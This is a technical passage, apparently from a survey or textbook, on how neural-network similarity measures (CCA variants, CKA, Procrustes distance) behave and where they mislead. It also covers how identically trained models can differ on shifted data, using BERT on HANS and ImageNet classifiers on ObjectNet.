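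The paper's main finding is that a trained network needs few directions. Raghu and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, used SVCCA to find the directions the networks shared most closely, and restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the top few of those directions without retraining. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. When they kept individual neurons instead, whether random or the most active, they needed far more than 25 to reach the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the directions two networks share matter for the task, at least for images like those in CIFAR-10.

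Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that the plain average of the canonical correlations still mixed signal with noise. They compared a layer at successive points in training with the same layer at the end. Some directions settled early and stayed stable, but many canonical correlations kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. They concluded that the directions that kept drifting were probably noise.

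Their variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps every correlation but weights it by how much of the layer's activity it accounts for. Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical direction of layer X, scaled to length 1, and let x_j be the layer's centered neurons. Then

αᵢ = Σ_j |hᵢ·x_j|, and the score is Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ.

The PWCCA score depends on which layer supplies the weights. In the small example, both directions of X get a weight of 2, so the score is the plain mean, 0.8. If we take the weights from Y instead, y₁'s direction gets a weight of 2 and y₂'s gets 10, because y₂ has large activations. The score becomes (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.6)/12 ≈ 0.67.

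Morcos and colleagues tested projection weighting on artificial layers of 200 neurons. A chosen number of neurons carried a common signal, and the rest carried weak, unrelated noise. With 20 signal neurons, the true mean correlation is 0.1, although the layers share all of their signal. As the proportion of signal neurons fell, the plain mean increasingly underestimated what the layers had in common. The projection-weighted score changed little, and SVCCA's performance was between the two.

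They then used PWCCA to compare networks that had learned CIFAR-10 with networks that had only memorised it. Five networks trained on the correct labels and five on randomly shuffled labels, with the same shuffle for all five. Both groups reached almost zero training error. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In the later layers, the networks with correct labels were clearly more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks that had learned the real task.

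On the training images, the networks within each group gave nearly identical outputs, yet comparing their hidden layers already showed a difference between the groups. On test images, only the networks trained with correct labels still gave similar outputs. But memorising random labels is very different from normal learning, so the result does not show that PWCCA could separate two networks that both generalise well and rely on different attributes.

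The same study reports that wider networks learned more similar representations and that, across pairs of networks, the distance between representations correlated at −0.96 with test accuracy. Width varied with both quantities, so we cannot infer from this correlation how well similarity would predict accuracy among networks of equal width. In another experiment, PWCCA distance grouped 200 networks of one design into five clusters that followed their learning rates (the size of the steps in training). These clusters almost perfectly matched groups that earlier work had found by deleting parts of each network and measuring the loss of accuracy, so in this case representational similarity tracked a difference in how the networks respond to damage.

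### Should a measure ignore linear changes?

Multiplying a layer's activations X by an invertible matrix A leaves the subspace its neurons span unchanged. CCA depends only on that subspace, so it gives XA the same score as X. Adding a constant to a neuron doesn't change the score either, because centering removes the constant. SVCCA's score is unaffected by an invertible matrix only when its first step retains the same subspace. PWCCA's score can change because of its weights. In the small example, dividing y₂'s activations by ten raises the score weighted by Y from 0.67 to 0.87, while plain CCA stays at 0.8.

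Raghu and colleagues want the measure to ignore invertible linear changes so that they can compare networks whose neurons have no natural alignment. The next layer can undo any such change, as in the earlier two-layer network with W₂Q⁻¹. Morcos and colleagues add that a layer's activations typically pass through a linear map plus a constant before the rest of the network uses them. On this view, if two layers differ only by an invertible linear change, the rest of the network can do the same things with either, so a measure should treat them as equivalent.

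Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but object that training is sensitive to such changes. Even for a linear model, gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, or if many solutions fit the data equally well, the scale of the inputs affects which solution it reaches. They also cite the popularity of batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, as evidence that scale matters.

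The example with shapes and backgrounds shows how much scale can matter. Suppose one layer holds the shape at full size and the background at a tenth of its size, (s, b/10), and another layer holds (s/10, b). An invertible linear map turns one into the other, so their CCA score is 1. Suppose we then train a new linear output on each layer by gradient descent, starting from weights of zero, on images where the background always matches the shape. Each weight grows in proportion to the size of its input, so the first layer's output becomes 0.99s + 0.01b and the second's becomes 0.01s + 0.99b. Both fit the training images perfectly, but they give opposite answers for a cow on sand because the first depends mostly on the shape and the second mostly on the background.

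Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale carries information that networks share. They plotted images by their positions along the two largest principal components of a hidden layer, and the plots looked similar for two networks that started from different random weights. Distances between images depend mainly on these large components and have proved useful in practice, for example in transferring the style of one picture to another. CCA gives two networks the same score whether they match only in their largest components or only in their smallest.

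One proposed alternative is a measure that ignores rotations, reflections and uniform scaling but detects other linear changes. Centered kernel alignment meets this condition, as does Procrustes distance if both layers are first scaled to the same overall size. The objection about training matters most for predicting whether two networks will behave alike when someone will train further layers on the representation. If neither network will be trained further, the next layer's weights are fixed and can compensate for any scale.

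### Layers wider than the number of inputs

Kornblith and colleagues also prove that similarity measures invariant to invertible linear transformations are useless for very wide layers. Let X and Y be two representations of the same n inputs, each with p neurons and rank n, which requires p ≥ n. If a similarity measure s is invariant to invertible linear transformations of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every representation Z.

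To prove this, note that the n rows of X are linearly independent. We can therefore add p − n further rows to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same for Y to make Y′. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′, which is invertible. Then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation give XA = Y. Since s is blind to A,

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Such a measure would give the same score to a trained layer and to a layer of random numbers.

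CCA first centers each matrix so that its columns sum to zero. The last row is then minus the sum of the others, so the rank is at most n − 1. The proof still works with a small change. If X and Y are centered and have rank n − 1, their first n − 1 rows are linearly independent, and the same construction gives an invertible A that maps those rows of X to those of Y. A also maps the last row of X to that of Y, because each is minus the sum of the other rows in its matrix. So the scores already become uninformative at n − 1 neurons.

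When both layers span the whole space of centered columns, every canonical correlation is 1. PWCCA also gives 1, because it takes a weighted average of these correlations. SVCCA can give a lower score only if its first step drops enough directions.

The problem starts well before the layers reach that width. Two subspaces with p₁ and p₂ dimensions, inside a space of n − 1 dimensions, must share at least p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1) dimensions, and each shared dimension adds a correlation of 1. In the small example above, the minimum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. Any two layers with two independent neurons each would therefore have a perfect correlation on four inputs, so the one between x₁ + x₂ and y₁ is not evidence that the layers are similar.

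Chance also raises the correlations that don't have to be perfect. If two layers contain independent random numbers, the expected mean squared correlation is p₂/(n − 1), where p₂ is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of inputs. For two layers of 512 neurons, that is about 0.05 with 10,000 images and 0.51 with 1,000. A CCA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs were used to compute it.

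Image networks are especially prone to this problem because flattening their grids of activations produces very wide layers. Kornblith and colleagues note that some of these layers have more neurons than the training set has images. When comparing the same layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each grid position as a separate input. With 10,000 images and 64 neurons at each position of an 8 × 8 grid, the matrix then has 640,000 rows and 64 columns instead of 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The rows are not fully independent because neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the image.

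### Shape and background again

Networks F and G, the cow and camel classifiers, illustrate what CCA measures without the problems that wide layers cause. F's hidden layer holds only the shape s, and G's holds only the background b. With one neuron per layer, CCA reduces to the absolute value of the ordinary correlation between s and b. Shape and background match in 99% of the training images and conflict in 1%, so the correlation is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. On balanced data, where they match half the time, it is 0.

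Neither network changed between the two measurements. The score of 0.98 reflects how closely backgrounds correlated with shapes in the training images, and someone who didn't know how F and G work would have no reason to doubt it. Suppose that two networks both rely on shape, but each hidden neuron also carries independent noise with a variance of 0.05, compared with 1 for the shape. Their correlation is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, so they score as less similar than F and G.

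Canonical correlation analysis can distinguish F from G on balanced data because each hidden layer holds only one attribute. Now suppose that both networks' hidden layers hold s and b, but one network predicts from s and the other from b. The two layers span the same subspace, so every canonical correlation is 1 on both the training data and balanced data, even though the predictions conflict on half of the balanced images. The table also includes a pair of networks that both predict from shape, one of which holds the background without using it.

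| Hidden layers | Outputs read | CCA, training data | CCA, balanced data | Mismatch, training data | Mismatch, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s; b | s; b | 0.98 | 0 | 1% | 50% |
| s and b; s and b | s; b | 1 | 1 | 1% | 50% |
| s and b; s | s; s | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The last two pairs have identical CCA scores, but one pair always agrees and the other disagrees on half of the balanced images. On balanced data, the network that holds both attributes also scores 1 against both F and G, while F and G score 0 against each other. A layer that contains everything in a narrower one gets a perfect score because CCA averages over the narrower layer's neurons.

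The example shows the difference between information that is present in a layer and information that the network uses. Information is present if some decoder could recover it from the layer's activations. The network uses it if changing that information, and nothing else, would change the network's output. Researchers often test for presence with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that they train on a frozen representation. A probe could predict the background perfectly from the layer that holds both attributes, even when the background has no effect on the network's output.

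In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) prove that CCA and centered kernel alignment measure the average agreement between the best linear readouts from two layers over a range of decoding tasks. An outside observer would fit these readouts, and they need not resemble the weights the network itself applies. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) concludes that several common measures, including centered kernel alignment and Procrustes distance, "were never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence".

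A different representational measure would not help with the pair of networks whose layers both hold s and b. These layers can have identical activations on every input, and a measure that uses only those activations could not distinguish them. The networks differ in the outgoing weights. Comparing a later layer, after one network has discarded the background and the other the shape, would reveal the difference, provided the inputs include enough images where the two attributes conflict.

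SVCCA can even remove the evidence before the comparison begins. In a layer that holds s and b, the training images vary along two directions, s + b and s − b. The direction s − b is zero whenever shape and background match, and it accounts for exactly 1% of the variance. A rule that keeps 99% of the variance therefore drops it as noise, although it is the only direction that distinguishes a cow on sand from a camel on grass. (The rule in the appendix to *SVCCA*, which adds up singular values, would keep it.)

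The experiment in which 25 directions performed nearly as well as all 512 has the same weakness. It restricts the layer and measures the effect on the output, so it tests whether the network uses those directions, which a correlation does not. But suppose we restrict the layer of a shape-reading network to s + b. Its output becomes (s + b)/2, which is right on the 99% of training images where the attributes match and undecided on the rest. Accuracy on the training distribution barely drops, but the network can no longer classify half of the balanced images.

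## Procrustes distance and centered kernel alignment as alternatives

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores how strongly a layer's activations vary along each direction, but the orthogonal Procrustes distance and centered kernel alignment (CKA) both take this into account. Let X and Y be the two representations, centered as for CCA, and let ‖X‖ be the Frobenius norm of X, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

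### How the two measures work

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two layers after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Researchers usually divide each matrix by its overall size first, so that a layer with larger activations doesn't count as different for that reason alone. If one layer has fewer neurons, they can add columns of zeros. They then look for the rotation or reflection Q that brings YQ as close as possible to X:

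d² = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σ σᵢ,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY. To get the right-hand side, multiply out the square. Rotating Y doesn't change its size, so only the cross term depends on Q, and the best Q makes that term equal to the sum of the singular values. After the scaling step, d² lies between 0 (identical up to rotation) and 2.

CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing neural networks, compares inputs before it compares layers. For each layer, we build a table K = XXᵀ with one row and one column per input. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the layer's activations for inputs i and j, so it is large when the layer responds to them in a similar way. The second layer gives a table L = YYᵀ of the same size, however many neurons it has. Linear CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between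 the two lists:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

The second form gives the same number without building the large tables. Its numerator is the sum of the squared singular values of XᵀY, whereas the Procrustes formula sums the same singular values without squaring them. CKA lies between 0 and 1.

CKA can also measure similarity between inputs with other kernels, such as the RBF kernel, which gives more weight to inputs that lie close together. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF kernel gave similar results to the dot product in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear (dot product) version.

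In the small example from the previous section, with four inputs and two neurons per layer, the mean canonical correlation was 0.8. The squared entries of XᵀY sum to 80, ‖XᵀX‖ is 2.83 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 100.1, so CKA is only 0.28. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.89. Neuron y₂ strongly affects both scores because its activations are large, and it correlates imperfectly with the other layer. If we divide y₂'s activations by ten, CKA rises to 0.75 and the squared Procrustes distance falls to 0.36, while CCA stays at 0.8.

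| Change to one layer | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | blind | blind | blind |
| Rotating or reflecting the axes | blind | blind | blind |
| Multiplying all activations by one number | blind | blind | blind |
| Adding a constant to a neuron for every input | blind | blind | blind |
| Multiplying neurons by different numbers | blind | sensitive | sensitive |
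| Other invertible linear changes | blind | sensitive | sensitive |

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotations because, if the initial weights are random with no preferred direction, rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the distribution of paths that training can take, whereas an arbitrary linear change does. They also point out that a measure that ignores both rotations and the separate rescaling of neurons must ignore every invertible linear change, because any such change is a rotation followed by a rescaling and another rotation.

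The Procrustes distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so it can serve as a distance when researchers cluster many networks. CKA scores don't satisfy it.

### How each measure weights directions

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, analyse a simple case that separates the three measures. Suppose two layers vary along the same directions but by different amounts, so that they have the same singular vectors and different singular values, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … . CCA gives a perfect score as long as none of the values is zero. The squared Procrustes distance is Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². CKA is

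Σ aᵢ²bᵢ² / √(Σ aᵢ⁴ · Σ bᵢ⁴),

so the largest singular values dominate it. A direction with three times the singular value of another counts 81 times as much in Σ aᵢ⁴.

For example, suppose two layers each have one singular value of 10, and their other nine singular values are all 3 in the first layer and all 0.3 in the second. The nine smaller directions carry 45% of the variance in the first layer and less than 1% in the second. CKA is still 0.97. The squared Procrustes distance after scaling, which ranges from 0 to 2, is 0.40.

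Ding and colleagues saw the effect of this weighting in BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, smallest first, and measured how much this changed the layer. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERT models trained from different seeds. With CKA, the difference became detectable only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. With the Procrustes distance, the difference became detectable at about 85% of components deleted (accuracy 70%), and with projection-weighted CCA at about 55% (accuracy 75%).

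In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) write CCA and CKA in a common form. Both measures sum the squared overlaps between each principal component of one layer and each principal component of the other. CCA weights these overlaps equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two components' variances. CKA is therefore less sensitive than CCA to noise in low-variance directions, but it can miss an important attribute that a layer stores in those directions.

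### Shape and background at different scales

The previous section described two layers that hold shape and background at different scales, (s, 0.1b) and (0.1s, b). On balanced data, where s and b are uncorrelated, XᵀY has two diagonal entries proportional to 0.1 and zeros elsewhere. The numerator of CKA is then 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the denominator is almost 1, so CKA is about 0.02. On the training data, s and b have a correlation of 0.98, so the large neuron of one layer correlates strongly with the large neuron of the other.

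| | CCA | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Balanced data | 1 | 0.02 | 1.60 |

On balanced data, whether these layers count as identical or almost unrelated depends on the choice of measure. With CKA or Procrustes, the choice of data matters just as much. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that, in general, a CKA score from a finite set of inputs establishes similarity only for the representations of those inputs, unless the set is rich enough to determine how the networks behave on the rest of the task.

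Whether the low score on balanced data is a useful warning depends on what happens after the layer. If someone trains a new output on each layer with the original training images, the warning is useful because the new outputs conflict, as in the previous section. But if the existing outputs are kept and have weights of (1, 0) and (10, 0), both networks compute exactly s and always agree, even though CKA between their hidden layers is 0.02.

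CKA and the Procrustes distance can also overstate similarity. Like CCA, they ignore the output weights, so two networks with identical hidden layers get a perfect score even if one predicts from shape and the other from background.

### Changing CKA without changing the predictions

A layer can store an unused attribute at any scale. If the extra neuron has activation t·b in the variant of F that stores the background without using it, then on balanced data the CKA between the hidden layers of F and this variant is 1/√(1 + t⁴), which is 0.71 for t = 1 and 0.01 for t = 10. *Contravariance Theory* proves more generally that there are pairs of networks that compute the same function and whose linear CKA tends to zero.

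Geometrically, raising t moves the images with grass away from the images with sand, along an axis that the output ignores. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed this operation, which they call subset translation. Take a layer's centered activations, leave a share ρ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, CKA between the original and the altered layer approaches

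[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · [‖m‖² / mean of ‖x‖²] · √D,

where m is the average activation vector of the inputs that stayed put, and ‖x‖² is the squared length of one input's activation vector. D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², computed from the variances λᵢ of the principal components. It estimates how many directions a layer effectively uses, and equals k if k directions have equal variance and the rest have none.

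The formula also applies to moving a single image because, after centering, this is equivalent to moving all the others in the opposite direction. For one image out of 10,000, the formula's first factor is about 0.0001. If that image's activation vector has average length and the layer effectively uses 25 directions, CKA approaches 0.0005 as the image moves farther away, even though the other 9,999 images haven't moved relative to each other.

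The shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's incoming weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. It also has little effect on CCA. Every weighted sum of neurons that is perpendicular to the shift keeps its values, so two layers of 512 neurons still share at least 511 dimensions, and their mean canonical correlation is at least 511/512. But for the single shifted image, the square of the scaled Procrustes distance approaches 1.98 out of a maximum of 2.

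The formula also shows that CKA depends on the data. In balanced data, images with sand show cows as often as camels, so m is zero and the CKA between F and its variant falls to 0 as t grows. In the training data, nearly all images with sand show camels, so m is −0.98 and the CKA never falls below 0.96. F and G also have a CKA of 0.96 on the training data, so that score can occur there whether or not two networks share a mechanism.

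Davari and colleagues tested the theory on a nine-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 training images and found the planes that best separate the ten classes. They then moved the activations for a group of images in a direction that didn't cross those planes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell quickly towards 0, even though one linear classifier could still classify both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for a single image also lowered CKA, but only when they were moved very far.

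Researchers often draw a CKA map, a grid that shows the CKA between every pair of layers in a network. In another experiment, Davari and colleagues changed the classifier's weights by training it further, both to match a CKA map of their choice and to keep its outputs close to the original ones. The classifier's accuracy before this training was 85.9%.

| Target for the linear CKA map | Accuracy afterwards |
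|---|---|
| High similarity between first and last layer | 85.4% |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4% |
| Pictures, including a Christmas tree and a goblin | 85.3–85.7% |

They also made wide networks produce the CKA map of a narrow one. This removed a block pattern that earlier work had used to draw conclusions about how wide networks behave, yet accuracy changed little. The classifier they had trained to have similar layers throughout had shifted a set of images from a single class away from the rest, although they had not specified this subset translation in training.

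The predictions may have changed even though the accuracies are similar, because two classifiers with error rates of 14.1% and 14.6% can disagree on anywhere from 0.5% to 28.7% of the inputs. The network was trained to match the original outputs, so disagreement near the upper end is unlikely, but measuring the prediction mismatch would have given stronger evidence. The experiment also changes similarities between layers of one network, while most questions about shared mechanisms concern two networks.

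CKA can also be high between networks that have learned very different things. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier with one that had memorised random labels and with an untrained one. CKA was relatively high between their early layers, although the filters looked very different and linear probes trained on those layers' activations performed differently. Similar images may produce similar activations in an early layer regardless of its weights, which is why some researchers remove the effect of similarity between inputs before computing CKA.

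Davari and colleagues write that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications. But others do occur, and they cite earlier work which found that a few dominant images caused the block pattern in large networks. They recommend using several measures together and being particularly careful with downloaded models whose training is unknown. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) responds to such doubts with a variant of CKA that first approximates the curved, lower-dimensional surface on which high-dimensional data tend to lie.

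### Too few inputs

Unlike CCA, CKA doesn't automatically become 1 when both layers have more neurons than there are inputs. It still rises. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for matrices of unrelated random numbers. For two layers with p neurons each and n inputs, it simplifies to

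CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

Two unrelated layers of 512 neurons would score about 0.05 with 10,000 inputs and 0.34 with 1,000. Two layers of 100,000 neurons, a size that flattened image layers can reach, would score 0.99 with 1,000 inputs.

The excess comes from the diagonals of the two similarity tables. Each diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it is large and positive in both tables even if the layers have nothing in common. A corrected estimator leaves out the diagonals and adjusts for the centering, and its score can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while the corrected version correctly showed no similarity at every size.

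They then compared two image networks with recordings from people's brains, using the same pictures for both. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that the responses no longer matched the pictures. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI recordings and made no difference for MEG recordings. Corrected CKA was zero on the shuffled data, and on the real data it showed a small similarity for fMRI and none for MEG. Without the shuffled control, a reader could have taken the high ordinary scores as evidence that the networks process images like brains do.

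The number of inputs needed for a stable CKA estimate depends on the kernel. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, a 2024 paper, found that linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 ImageNet images. CKA with an RBF kernel that concentrates on very close neighbours still varied slightly more, even with 30,000 images.

### Too few neurons

Recording only some of a layer's neurons makes two systems look less similar than they are. This mainly affects neuroscience, where electrodes reach a small fraction of a brain region. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so the problem arises there only if they subsample a layer.

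Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that the correction for few inputs leaves this error in place. The numerator of CKA compares neurons from different systems, but the denominator compares each system with itself and so includes pairs in which a neuron meets itself. These pairs inflate the denominator. If each recording has Q neurons and each full system has participation ratio γ, CKA shrinks on average by a factor of about

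1 / [1 + (γ − 1)/Q].

With γ = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly aligned systems would score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues' estimator also leaves out pairs that match a neuron with itself. In simulations of this kind, it recovered the true value of 1 even with few neurons. Some bias remains because a ratio of unbiased estimates is not unbiased, but they found it much smaller than the error the estimator removes.

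Kang and colleagues explain the same loss through principal components. A strong component of the full system stays recognisable in a small sample of neurons, but below a critical strength it mixes with the others until its measured direction is nearly arbitrary. This reduces its overlap with the other system's components, which lowers CCA and CKA. The theory closely matched their results from subsampling the activations of an image network. They also propose a way to estimate the full system's similarity by assuming that its components' variances decline according to a power law. This method can recover only the leading components, because the sample contains too little information about the weaker ones.

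Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. They therefore study a related quantity that does have one. The centered kernel distance (CKD) is the distance between the two similarity tables, after dividing each by the number of neurons and averaging over pairs of inputs:

CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩,

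where ⟨K, L⟩ is the average product of matching entries in the centered tables. It contains the same three terms as CKA but subtracts instead of dividing, which is why unbiased estimates of the terms give an unbiased total. The price is that CKD depends on the overall scale of the activations.

For M inputs and N_X and N_Y recorded neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. Xiong and colleagues prove that the variance of their estimate is at most a constant times CKD²·ε + ε². The input space's dimension doesn't appear in this rate, so photographs need not require far more samples than simple stimuli. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons per system, ε is 0.03. Increasing only the inputs to 10,000 would reduce ε to about 0.02, while using 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons per system would reduce it to 0.003. In practice, it is better to keep the numbers of inputs and neurons roughly equal, if recording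 costs allow.

The theorem gives the rate at which the error shrinks, but it can't be used to compute error bars because its constant is not known precisely. Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating error bars by repeatedly resampling both inputs and neurons, except when CKD is close to zero, where resampling becomes unreliable.

They also trained image networks on ImageNet and estimated the CKD between them separately on ImageNet test images and on images from a different collection. The error shrank at a similar rate in both cases. Similarity is therefore about as easy to measure on shifted data as on familiar data, but each estimate applies only to the distribution its images came from.

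## Classifiers that agree in distribution and differ outside it

Networks F and G are invented, so they can't show whether ordinary training produces such pairs. Researchers can test this by training the same network many times on the same data and changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. They then compare the resulting networks on familiar and shifted data.

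### A hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, did this with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. Users then fine-tune BERT by training it further on a smaller labelled dataset for a particular task. The task here was natural language inference, in which the network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

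McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, always starting from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

The 100 models behaved similarly on held-out MNLI examples. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, a mean mismatch of 6.9%. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526.

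The models agree much more than their accuracies require. Two models with error rates of 16% could disagree on up to 32% of the examples, and would disagree on about 28% if their errors were independent. Correcting for accuracy therefore makes the models look even more alike.

The second dataset, HANS, tests for three shortcuts a network could learn from MNLI. The most important one here is lexical overlap, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The other two assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, or any complete clause within it. Overlap is a useful clue in MNLI because entailed hypotheses tend to share many words with their premises. But "the lawyer thanked the judge" does not entail "the judge thanked the lawyer". For each shortcut, HANS includes examples where it gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one.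 HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Examples | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| of these: subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| of these: premise with a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
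| of these: passive premise | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Two models' mismatch is at least the difference between their error rates, so the best and worst models must disagree on at least 66% of the examples with subject and object swapped. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better models as using syntax and the worse ones as using something like a bag of words, which ignores word order. The two groups also match separate regions of low loss. The difference is still one of degree, since even the best model was right on only 55% of the examples where word overlap misleads, and all 100 models failed on passives.

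These figures show that models with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data can rely on word order to very different degrees. They don't measure how often two of the models would make different predictions in normal use, because HANS was not designed to be a sample of ordinary writing.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many equally good solutions, and that small random differences determine which one it reaches. They expected even more variation if someone also repeated the pretraining.

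### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI again stayed within one percentage point (83.4% to 84.4%), while accuracy on HANS varied with both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seed. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.07, so choosing a model by its MNLI score would have been a poor way to find one that does well on HANS.

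D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those networks behave differently on other data, because nothing in the procedure favours the ones that behave as intended. They found examples in several fields, including medical imaging and the prediction of kidney injury from hospital records.

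In one image classification case, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million other images. They tested both groups on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
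| Mean mismatch on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Mean mismatch on ImageNet, classes shared with ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Mean mismatch on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Mismatch more than doubled on ObjectNet for the classes it shares with ImageNet, but the networks also made many more errors there, so their predictions could differ more often. Mismatch divided by error rate is 0.66 for ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet. For BiT, it rises from 0.46 to 0.53. Relative to their errors, the networks are therefore about as similar on ObjectNet as on ImageNet, and the rise in raw mismatch is weak evidence that they use different mechanisms.

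The spread of accuracies is better evidence. The standard deviation of the ResNet-50 copies' accuracies was 0.1 percentage points on ImageNet, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, where the mean accuracy was 19.7%. Some copies had learned something that made them consistently better at recognising pixelated images, which could not be predicted from their ordinary test scores.

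Any such comparison has to allow for chance, because equally good networks can score differently on a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this effect by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on the underlying distribution. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation reflected real differences in accuracy between the fine-tuned networks.

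D'Amour and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the spread in accuracy by comparing it with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the networks. The spread among the ResNet-50 copies was consistent with chance on ImageNet (p = 0.203) but larger than expected by chance on ObjectNet (p = 0.002).

Another of their cases tests directly whether a network relies on a particular attribute. They fine-tuned the five pretrained copies of BERT, again 20 times each, to rate how similar two sentences are. For each profession in a list, they compared the ratings of two sentence pairs. For example, one pair was "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and the other was "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A network that does not associate the profession with either gender should rate both pairs the same. They then measured how strongly the difference between the ratings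 correlated, across professions, with the share of women in each profession in the United States.

All 100 models did the main task well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. But the correlation between their ratings and the gender statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the corresponding gender correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender correlations on this task, so the models had learned part of the shortcut before fine-tuning.

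Reliance on gender was only weakly related to performance on either task (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08), so a network can do well without relying heavily on gender. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of such a test apply to one trained network rather than to its architecture.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

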